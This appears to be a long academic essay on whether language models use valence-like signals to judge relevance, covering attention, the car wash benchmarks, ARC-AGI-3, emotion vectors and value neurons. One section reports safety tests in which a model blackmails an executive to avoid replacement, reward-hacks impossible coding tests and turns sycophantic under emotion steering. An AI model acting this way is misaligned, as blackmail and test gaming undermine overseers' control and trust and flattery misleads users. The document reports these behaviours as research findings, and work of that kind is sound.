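Here qᵢ · kⱼ multiplies the query and key entry by entry and adds the results, d is the number of entries in each vector, and the sum covers every token up to and including i.

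Suppose the model is processing "car" in the phrase "wash the car". With invented vectors of four entries, √d is 2. If the query for "car" is (2, 0, 1, 0), the weights are as follows:

| Token | Key | q · k | Divided by 2 | exp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wash | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| car | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

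The model adds up the three values in these proportions and uses the result to update its vector for "car", which now carries information about washing. A real model does this many times in parallel at each of its layers.

Millière and Buckner describe attention weights as reflecting "contextual relevance". More exactly, they reflect what has helped to predict the next token. Attention also avoids part of the trouble Dennett's R2D1 had, because the model computes a weight for every earlier token in the prompt but doesn't go fact by fact through everything it has learned.

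However, attention can only weigh tokens that are already in the model's input. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash usually doesn't mention that the car has to be there. The model has to supply that fact from what it has learned.

### Where evaluation enters

The prediction error is an evaluative signal because it scores predictions as better or worse, but the score doesn't depend on whether the events in the text are good or bad for anyone. Developers usually add other kinds of signals after this first stage of training, called pretraining.

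| Stage | Source of the evaluative signal | What the signal favours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The actual next token | Accurate predictions |
| Training on preferences | People's rankings of answers | Answers that people find helpful, honest and harmless |
| Training on tasks | Often a program that checks the result | Correct solutions |
| Ordinary use | None from the training software | – |

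In a common form of preference training, developers first train a separate reward model to give each answer a score r that predicts people's choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. If people prefer "drive" to "walk" in the car wash example, the model may learn that the car has to be at the car wash, or only that "drive" is the safer answer to questions of this kind.

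When someone uses the finished model, nobody supplies the correct next token, so there is no prediction error to calculate. The parameters normally stay fixed, as in the household robot with frozen settings. Training may still have left the model with internal states that evaluate things as it works, and emotion vectors are one candidate. Learning by prediction doesn't rule this out, and Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from a model's training objective that it only predicts tokens.

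### Borrowed relevance

A model that has only been pretrained is the best test of whether judging relevance requires affect, because prediction error was the only evaluative signal in its training. Such a model follows instructions poorly but continues text plausibly, which requires it to pick out the relevant parts of the context. If it contains no valence signal, it judges relevance without affect, unless affect is defined so broadly that any evaluative signal counts, even prediction error.

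Someone who thinks agents need affect can answer, building on Heylighen and Durt, that the model gets its sense of relevance from the people who wrote the text. This is probably true of much of what it learns, but it explains where the ability came from and doesn't show that the model needs affect to use it. The writers' feelings are no more active in the model than the first robot's rewards are in a second robot with the same settings.

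Prediction can also teach a model to find relevant facts when its training data reflects little human feeling. Millière and Buckner describe Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip one square, the network's next move changed to fit the altered board. The lists contained no remarks about what mattered, and the players' feelings would hardly help anyone learn which moves are legal.

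Othello is a small world with fixed rules, so this result doesn't show that prediction alone is enough in an open one. Later research suggests that the network had learned many local, sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent picture of the board. Such rules usually give the right answer, but they can fail when a familiar cue conflicts with an unstated fact.

### Fifty metres to the car wash

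The car wash question creates this conflict. In February 2026, a social media user reported asking four chat assistants whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly every time.

Li and colleagues examined seven models whose parameters are public. They asked about a car wash 100 metres away, a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away, with six wordings of each question. They didn't ask the models to write an answer, but measured how probable each model made the two possible answers:

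s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

Six of the models preferred walking on every wording of the car wash question. Together, these six got 9 of 108 prompts right across all three scenarios. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving on 16 of its 18 prompts.

The researchers then hid either the distance or the purpose of the trip. Hiding the distance moved every model towards driving, while hiding the purpose had smaller and less consistent effects. The size of the difference depended heavily on how the words were hidden, so the researchers relied more on a second experiment that varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop.

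A model that accounted for the need to have the car at the car wash would choose driving at every distance. None of the seven models did this. In each one, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for the car wash and for coffee, though it was weaker throughout for the car wash. Qwen3-32B, for example, switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The purpose of the trip therefore influenced the choice, but only as one consideration weighed against distance.

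GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash question right for a similar reason. It favoured walking only slightly even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so a small effect from the car wash was enough to make it choose driving. Its correct answer is therefore poor evidence that it had worked out where the car needed to be.

This experiment measured the models' answers before they could write out any reasoning, so it is a good test of which cues influence a model first, but not of what the model can work out.

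### Stating the task first

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, let a model write before it answered. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of six sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| Adviser, plus describe the situation and task before the action and result | 85% |
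| Adviser, plus both the facts and the steps | 95% |
| All of these, plus further background | 100% |

Telling the model facts such as the make of the car and that it was parked in the driveway helped much less than instructing it to state the task, even though the instruction gave it no new information about the car. In all 17 successful trials with that instruction alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task in terms of the person.

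The model could also make the missing inference when given a hint. After the model, with no instructions, recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. Because the question was leading, this result shows that the model had the necessary knowledge but not that it could have found the problem alone.

The order in which a model gives its reasoning and its conclusion also matters. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same short instructions, and the model recommended driving in all 100 trials. When Jo placed the same steps inside a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview-coaching product, which also encouraged the model to lead with specifics, the success rate fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. In a separate trial, the model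 first recommended walking, then went through the steps, identified that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

Jo concludes that committing to an answer early prevents the reasoning from helping. The separate trial supports this, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways. Both studies also tested only one question on one family of models.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

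Li and colleagues built a larger test to find out whether correct answers reflect an understanding of the hidden requirement. It has 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. In each pair, the requirement applies in one version, and a small edit removes it from the other. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the problem of carrying something too heavy. In the car wash example, the equivalent edit would be to make the trip about buying a gift card, which can be done on foot.

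A model that always picks the cautious option gets the first version of every pair right and the second wrong. Li and colleagues therefore measure selectivity, which is how much more often a model chooses the cautious option when the requirement applies than when it doesn't. They ran ten models in July 2026, and had people judge the same scenarios. These are some of the results:

| | Cautious option when required | Cautious option when not required | Selectivity |
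|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 87.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 81.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 61.0 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 41.0 points |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 points |

The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed. Even so, the best model was about as selective as people.

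Sixteen of the pairs resemble the car wash in that something has to be at the destination. When that requirement applied, GPT-5.4 was right in only 47% of its answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. So by July, some models no longer made the original mistake and more often made the opposite one, treating a requirement as relevant when it wasn't.

This makes improvements harder to judge. Li and colleagues asked models to imagine that the most conspicuous thing or place in the question was unavailable. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 then chose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often when caution wasn't required, but hardly changed its answers when it was. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt in their main comparison clearly improved selectivity, by about four points.

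### Noticing the problem and carrying on

A model can also notice a relevant fact and fail to act on it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but contain many numbers that suggest a calculation. The underlying problems include carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling an electric car at a petrol station and paying with a photograph of banknotes.

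The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with the request 54.8% of the time. Eight of the 12 models did so less than 30% of the time. Models did worse when a request contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues selected and rewrote requests to make a strong model fail, so these figures don't indicate how often models fail in ordinary use.

Models often mentioned the problem and then helped anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of its answers and avoided the trap in another 27.1%, so it went along with about 62% of the requests whose flaw it had noticed. The corresponding share for Claude Opus 4.7 is about 20%. Wu and colleagues report a higher figure for GLM-5.1, 86.2%, because their calculation excludes answers that identified the flaw immediately and refused.

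Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked again, this time either revealing the flaw or asking about the relevant fact by itself. More than 90% of the answers were then correct. So the models usually had the knowledge, much as Dennett's R1 had stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon. But a model that is asked directly about the right fact no longer has to find it.

Telling models to check first whether a request was feasible also helped considerably. But every request in the benchmark was impossible, so a model that became more likely to judge any request impossible, even a feasible one, would have improved too.

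Both benchmarks predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so they describe what models could do in mid-2026 and may understate what the newest ones can do.

### Games without instructions

A different test, ARC-AGI-3, gives a better view of recent progress. It is a collection of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that measures progress towards general intelligence. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys or click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

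People could solve every game in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it appeared in March 2026, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 160 attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole.

Scores then rose quickly. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup. The model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the same setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

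With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The adapted setup preserves the model's earlier reasoning between turns and condenses it when it gets long. On the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it selects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for an earlier model from the same kind of change.

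Much of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from memory rather than from failing to see what matters on the screen. But deciding what to write down is itself a relevance judgment, because the player has to guess which details will matter later. The standard setup may be harder partly for this reason.

ARC-AGI-3 requires an agent to work out a lot for itself. The agent can click on any of 4,096 cells, most of which usually do nothing useful. The designers checked that random play of up to a million steps couldn't get past any level except the easy first one. The agent also has to discover what counts as winning, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes as choosing a target from the agent's "own intrinsic drive and environmental cues".

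The games don't show that an intrinsic drive is necessary, though. The player learns what success looks like from the easy first level, and the game moves on when the player completes a level, so the game itself provides an evaluative signal during play. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them, which looks more like careful modelling than a drive.

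The games are also easier than an open world in that a designer created everything in them, so whatever stands out is probably there for a reason. ARC Prize describes one competition entry that uses this in its fixed rules for exploratory clicks. The rules favour small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons and avoid kinds of object that have done nothing so far. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) reports that a program that explored systematically and learned nothing in advance solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in a preview version.

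The car wash question, by contrast, draws attention to a misleading detail and omits the decisive fact. A model could therefore do very well on ARC-AGI-3 and still recommend walking to the car wash. The rise from under 1% to 70.3% shows that models have become much better at discovering what matters in a small, unfamiliar world, but it is weaker evidence that they will think of a traveller's medicine when a flight is rescheduled.

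### Valence, inference or salience

The car wash mistake could have at least three causes. The model might fail to infer that walking leaves the car at home. The short distance might influence its answer too much. Or the model might represent the problem correctly without anything marking it as bad.

The evidence suggests that in most of the car wash failures, the model didn't infer an unstated requirement, partly because of a misleading cue. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, adding a clause that stated the requirement brought all ten models to 95–100% accuracy, while an irrelevant clause of similar length made almost no difference. The misleading cue was still there, so it did most of its harm when the model hadn't identified the requirement. Jo's results fit this explanation, since stating the task helped the model far more than adding facts did.

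A defender of affect could reply that people don't need to be told to state the task. Perhaps a slight unease makes them stop and check, in line with Evans's account of when a search should end. But Claude Opus 4.6 got every scenario of the car wash type right without special instructions, so a model can learn to make the check by itself. We can't tell from its answers whether a valence signal prompts the check.

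GLM-5.1 noticed that a request was impossible and helped anyway, so a missing inference can't explain its response. The model may lack a signal that marks the failure as bad, or preference training may have given it the wrong priorities, if people tended to rank helpful-looking answers above objections.

An experiment could separate these explanations by making three changes to the same question:

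| Cause of the mistake | State that walking leaves the car at home | Remove the distance | Strengthen an internal signal that the outcome is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inference | Corrects the answer | Little effect | Little effect, because the model hasn't identified the bad outcome |
| Misleading salience | Little effect while the distance remains | Corrects the answer | Little effect |
| Missing valence | The model repeats the fact but still recommends walking | Little effect | Corrects the answer |

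The researchers would also have to ask about buying a gift card at the car wash. If the stronger signal made the model recommend driving there too, the change would only have made the model more cautious. The first two changes only require editing the question, but the third requires researchers to find such a signal inside the model and alter it without changing the question's wording.

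## Whether language models carry and use valence-like signals

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found and altered valence-like signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their paper, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, reports that these signals affect the model's preferences and behavior. It is harder to tell whether a language model also relies on such signals to judge what is relevant, and only a few experiments come close to testing this.

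### Finding emotion vectors

Researchers call the numbers that represent a token at each layer of a model that layer's activations. An emotion vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues found their vectors in four steps:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. For each emotion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. The instructions told it to convey the emotion without naming it.
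3. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. From each emotion's average they subtracted the average for all the emotions.
4. They removed the patterns that varied most in unemotional conversations, because these probably had little to do with emotion.

Suppose, to simplify, that a layer has only two activations. If the stories about fear average (8, 9) and all the stories together average (5, 5), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). If a new text then produces the activations h = (10, 0), its fear reading is

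h · v = 10 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 6

To steer the model towards fear, researchers add a multiple of v to h. To remove the fear signal, they subtract the part of h that lies along v:

h − (h · v)v = (10, 0) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.4, −4.8)

The fear reading of the result is 0.

The 171 vectors differed mainly along a line from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. An emotion's position on this line correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant it is.

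### Signals that follow the meaning

To check that the vectors respond to more than emotional words, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages about taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and changed only the dose. The fear vector became more active as the dose became dangerous. In one version, a cheerful user reports that the pain has gone and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active when this user had taken 8,000 mg than 1,000 mg, so it reflected the danger rather than the mood the user expressed.

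The "8" and the "1" produced clearly different fear signals only in the model's later layers, so the model apparently had to connect the number with the drug before the signal rose, as we would expect from Ransom's argument from the knife. Similarly, when a user asked about a contract but forgot to attach it, the "surprised" vector was most active while the model was writing that it could see no file. In both cases the signal seems to follow the recognition of a relevant fact, though it could still influence what the model considers next.

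### Preferences

The researchers then asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher it tended to score (r = 0.71). For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

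To test whether the vectors affect these preferences, the researchers steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Steering towards "blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and steering towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% after the first change and 15% after the second. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that had predicted preferences more strongly also tended to change them more when used for steering (r = 0.85).

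The model has valence signals in the sense used here, because they are active while it judges and change what it chooses. But each question named both options, so in Linquist and Bartol's terms the signals affected the evaluation of options, which comes after someone has thought of the options.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that passes a set of tests that no honest solution can pass. It can admit this or engage in reward hacking, which here means passing the tests without doing what the task intends. Steering had large effects in both:

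| | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "calm" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmails the executive | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Cheats on a task of adding up lists | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cheats on seven coding tasks, with stronger steering | – | about 70% | about 65% | about 5% | about 10% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the released version too often recognized the scenario as a test. Valence alone doesn't explain the figures, since steering the model towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Mild steering towards anger made blackmail more likely, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its leverage.

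The vectors also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased it, while steering away from them reduced it but made the model harsher.

Two of the published transcripts suggest that steering affects what a model treats as relevant. In the list task, most of the test lists contained evenly spaced numbers, so a formula could produce the totals without adding up each list. An unsteered model tried the ordinary methods and concluded that the time limit was unreasonable. A model steered towards "desperate" went back to the test lists and found the pattern. In the other example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model's reply included the question of how many paintings had not come true. The model steered strongly towards "loving" encouraged the belief and never raised this question.

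Steering may have changed which facts the model retrieved, or only which ones it used or mentioned. We can't tell which from individual transcripts, and the model cheated on the list task 30% of the time even without steering.

### No lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent neural activity in the model comparable to the sadness that stays with a person who reads a cheerful sentence after receiving terrible news. The model's emotion vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the words it is reading or about to write, and the same vectors respond to the user, a character in a story and the assistant itself. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker was hiding it. It did well on dialogues similar to those it was trained on, but in ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional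 content.

Even without a persistent state, the model could behave consistently by using attention to retrieve earlier signals, so those signals could have a lasting influence. But the lack of such a state means the evidence is much better for a valence signal than for a lasting emotion-like state. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that their results do not show that the model feels anything.

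### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, started from reward, whereas emotion vectors start from human words for emotions. They looked inside the model for an estimate of value, here the model's chance of reaching the right answer. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict this chance from the activations of one layer, each of which they call a neuron, and used the temporal-difference error to correct the probe's predictions. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the least important, and found that it did about as well with fewer than 1% of them. They call the neurons that remained "value neurons".

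The value neurons give a real but rough estimate of whether a model will solve a problem. About 67% of the time, the estimate before the model had written any of its answer was higher for a problem it would solve than for one it would fail. That figure is an average across four models and two tests. Guessing would give 50%, and comparing the lengths of the questions gave 62%.

The researchers next set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model to zero. These are the percentages of correct answers:

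| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2 | 24.2 |

Across the original layer and three others, the average score on the mathematics test was 20.3%. Removing the same number of random neurons instead left the average at 74.6%.

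General damage to the model could produce similar results, so they don't establish that reasoning depends on an internal sense of value while memory doesn't. Suppose a mathematics problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 97.2% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve about 75% of such problems. If damage lowers the figure for each step to 90.5%, it will solve only 37%. On questions that take one step of recall, the model would lose just 7% of its correct answers, which would be easy to miss. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and warn that the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. Even if the neurons do carry value, a model without them might still select the right facts but make mistakes in using them.

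The "dopamine neurons" are named after brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected. To find them, the researchers stopped the model after each paragraph of a solution and had it finish the problem several times from there. They used the share of correct endings as the value at that point, and the change in value from one paragraph to the next as the error. They then trained a second probe to predict the larger errors, and it too needed only a few neurons. One of these neurons peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

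This probe can guide a search. At the end of each paragraph, the model generated four continuations, and a program kept the one the probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when the program chose among the four at random and 67.3% with the best alternative method. The activations therefore contain information about which continuation is promising, but an outside program made the selection, so the search doesn't show that the model uses this information in the same way.

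### Where the signals come from

Other models have similar structure. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the story method with two small open models and found correlations with human valence ratings of up to 0.76 and 0.83. One model represented valence most clearly in its early layers and the other in its later ones. Results for arousal, or how intense an emotion is, were much less consistent and depended on which model had written the stories. The paper did not test whether steering with the vectors changes behaviour. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) steered three small models and found that adding a "good news" direction made their responses to unemotional prompts more positive.

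Language models represent some of the evaluations that appraisal theorists describe. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found directions in the activations of Llama 3.2 1B for appraisals such as pleasantness and whether someone else caused an event. Altering them in the middle layers changed which emotion the model inferred from a description. *CAREBench* (2026) varied how relevant an event was to a person's goals, or how well it suited them, and most models changed the emotions they predicted accordingly. This shows that models can use relevance to predict emotion, but not that they use emotion to find what is relevant.

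A model doesn't need reward to develop a representation of valence. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found one in a version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text, with a correlation of 0.72. Training with reward seems to make use of such existing representations. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models that learned to navigate an emotionally neutral maze. The direction in their activations that distinguished punished from rewarded runs lined up with negative emotion concepts, and steering with it made the models describe themselves in negative terms.

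In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether such a signal affects a model's choices. A model wrote several short passages about visits to two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had it process the same text again, adding a positive or negative steering direction only during the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in. In five of seven models, the choice followed the hidden valence even though the text was the same. Most models could still repeat the passages accurately, so the steering had changed how they valued the zone without disturbing their memory of it.

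This is a close artificial counterpart to Damasio's covert somatic marker, since it biases the choice without leaving a trace in the text. The marker is attached to the zone more than to the model's own history, because steering passages about another person's visits had almost the same effect. Like any marker attached to a single thing, it could make a model avoid Zone K7 without helping it recognize when Zone K7 had become relevant.

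In the one family of models that Berg and Kaiser tested at several stages of training, hidden valence had almost no effect on choices at the end of pretraining. The effect appeared mainly during preference training, although the valence direction hardly changed. But Anthropic's pretrained model already had many of the same preferences as the finished model, so the link between valence and choice may sometimes form earlier.

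A pretrained model may already represent good and bad, which complicates using it to test whether judging relevance requires affect. We would need to know whether this representation affects what the model treats as relevant.

### Emotions or situations

Goldenberg and the psychologist James Gross accept that emotion vectors change a model's output but deny that this makes them emotions. They see no sign in Claude of the wider changes that emotions cause in people, such as narrower attention. They think the vectors are more like learned concepts of emotions.

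Some evidence connects emotion with attention in language models. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), a classifier identified the emotional tone of a passage with 86% accuracy from the model's attention patterns alone. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that emotional words in a user's message received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other words. But passages with different tones also contain different words, which would change the attention patterns anyway, and extra attention to emotional words shows that they are salient, not necessarily that they are relevant. A better test would keep the text the same, steer the model towards fear, and measure whether attention moves to the facts relevant to the danger. The design of a transformer allows such a shift, because the model computes its attention weights from the activations that steering alters.

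Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors track situations rather than emotions. People describe situations in emotional language, so a direction for "an agent running out of options" would look much like one for desperation. Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. When that model attempted an impossible proof, its "desperate" signal rose, then fell when it settled on a trivial approach. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" signals rose as it presented a proof that was wrong. In other tests, steering the model towards negative emotions made it less likely to take destructive actions, but so did steering it towards a "perfectionist" personality, which isn't an emotion.

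Peiris's explanation fits these cases well, although a person can also feel relieved about a wrong answer. If the explanation is correct, the vectors could matter more for relevance than they would as emotions. A signal for "running out of options" would help with the intercontext frame problem, because it identifies the kind of situation the agent is in. But it would do this by classifying the situation, and its good or bad associations might add nothing. Peiris proposes checking whether emotion vectors respond when a model conceals something it has done wrong, since Anthropic has published other internal measurements of such episodes but not emotion vector readings.

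### Steering and reliance

All of these experiments show that valence signals influence preferences and behavior, but they leave open whether models normally rely on those signals, because a model can respond to a signal that it doesn't normally depend on. To find out whether a model relies on a signal, researchers have to remove it.

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came nearest to doing this for a relevant fact. It tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, in a maze where a wind would carry it to a square worth either 15 points or −15. In some runs, a message announced the destination three moves before the wind arrived. Announcing the −15 square changed about 41% of the model's moves before the wind arrived, and announcing the 15-point square changed about 24%.

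The researchers then found a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones. Adding a realistic amount of it changed 3.8% of the moves in runs without an announcement, while random directions changed at most 1%. But removing it barely changed how the model used the announcement. The measured difference between the model's behavior after good and bad announcements fell only from 0.313 to 0.303.

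After the model was trained with reinforcement learning in mazes, removing the signal from three layers reduced the effect of the announcement by 19%, compared with 2% before. Training can therefore lead a model to rely on a valence signal, and the use of such signals may differ between language models.

This experiment has important limits. The announcement was a plain message that the model didn't have to find among other facts, and the wind was unavoidable, so the model couldn't use the announcement to escape. Li and colleagues also removed the signal only at the latest token and in at most three layers, so the same information could have reached the model's decision by another route.

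*Emotion2Skill* (2026) tests whether an agent's internal emotion signals help it choose which of its learned skills to use at each step of online shopping and simulated household tasks. The agent chose better when its selection system received a summary of these signals, and did worse when the researchers shuffled them so that they no longer matched the situation. This is good evidence that such signals can help an agent judge what is relevant. But the researchers had built a system to use them, and they leave open whether other information from inside the model would have helped as much.

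### The suppression experiment

A decisive experiment would remove valence from a model that has to find the relevant facts for itself. For example, the model could read 40 facts about a traveller whose flight has been rescheduled, then list the ones that now cause a problem. Two of the facts would be that the traveller takes medicine at noon and that the medicine will be in the plane's hold. A neutral version of the task would require the same inference about coloured blocks that a machine moves between boxes on a timetable, with nobody's interests at stake.

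The experiment would need these steps:

1. **Find the signals in several ways.** The researchers would use emotional stories, good and bad outcomes, and predictions of reward, because one method might miss what another finds.
2. **Remove them while the model reads and answers.** They would do this at every token and in every layer where the signals appear, then check that new probes can no longer detect valence and that the model's preferences among activities have weakened.
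3. **Keep general ability the same.** The model should do as well as before on recall, arithmetic and logical inference when it already has the relevant facts. As a control, the researchers would remove equally strong directions that have nothing to do with valence, such as indoors versus outdoors.
4. **Measure selection separately from use.** As in the proposed experiment on choosing a flat, the model would have to find the facts in one condition and would receive them in the other.

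The second step is difficult. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), subtracting a direction for moral value a single time did not work reliably, perhaps because the model stored the same information in several places, so the researchers subtracted it twice. In the two-number example, this changes the fear reading from 6 to −6, which reverses fear rather than removing it. A model treated this way might ignore the medicine because it now represented the danger as something good, and this would tell us little about how it would judge without valence.

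The third step is difficult too, because removing one direction can disturb others. *Centered Ablation* (2026) measures this for happiness, sadness, anger and fear by counting how often removing one emotion changes the model's next word in stories about the other three. An experiment on relevance would need a similar check on abilities unrelated to emotion.

The possible results would support different conclusions:

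| What gets worse without valence | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Finding facts in both versions | The model relies on valence to judge relevance in general |
| Finding facts only when the traveller's health is at stake | The model relies on valence to notice what matters to someone, but not for other relevance judgments |
| Using the facts, but not finding them | Valence helps after the model has judged what is relevant |
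| Neither | The model doesn't rely on the signals that the researchers removed |

The researchers should also count how many irrelevant facts the model lists. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that emotional steering shifts a model's criterion for judging hazards. A model could therefore find the medicine more often just because it had become more cautious. The paired scenarios in the car wash research were meant to detect this problem.

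Unlike the studies of brain injury, this experiment could be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75% in how often the model finds the decisive fact, researchers would need roughly 1,100 independent questions in each condition. A model can answer that many in an afternoon. A result in which nothing got worse would be harder to interpret, because some valence might remain in a form that no probe had found. But if the model's preferences had disappeared and it still found the medicine, a defender of affect would have to explain what any remaining valence was doing.

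## What this means for specifying an AI system's values

Whether a model relies on valence to find the traveller's medicine also matters to anyone specifying an AI system's values, that is, stating or training what the system should care about. No instruction mentions everything that matters. Someone who asks a household robot for coffee doesn't add that it should go round the vase in the hall, keep the door shut because of the dog and leave enough milk for the baby. The robot has to take the vase into account and ignore the pattern on the carpet without being told.

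### Side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. A reward for one thing in effect gives no value to anything else, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if that saves even a moment. AI safety researchers call this kind of damage a side effect. The designer could deduct points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every such accident in advance.

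In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues say that this seems related to the frame problem. The robot's designer has to state what an action *should* leave unchanged, much as McCarthy and Hayes had to state what it does leave unchanged. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) develops the comparison by dividing a reward into a part for the task and a part for the rest of the environment. Designers can anticipate most of what belongs in the task part because they are thinking about the task. They are more likely to get the other part wrong because it has to cover everything else that could happen.

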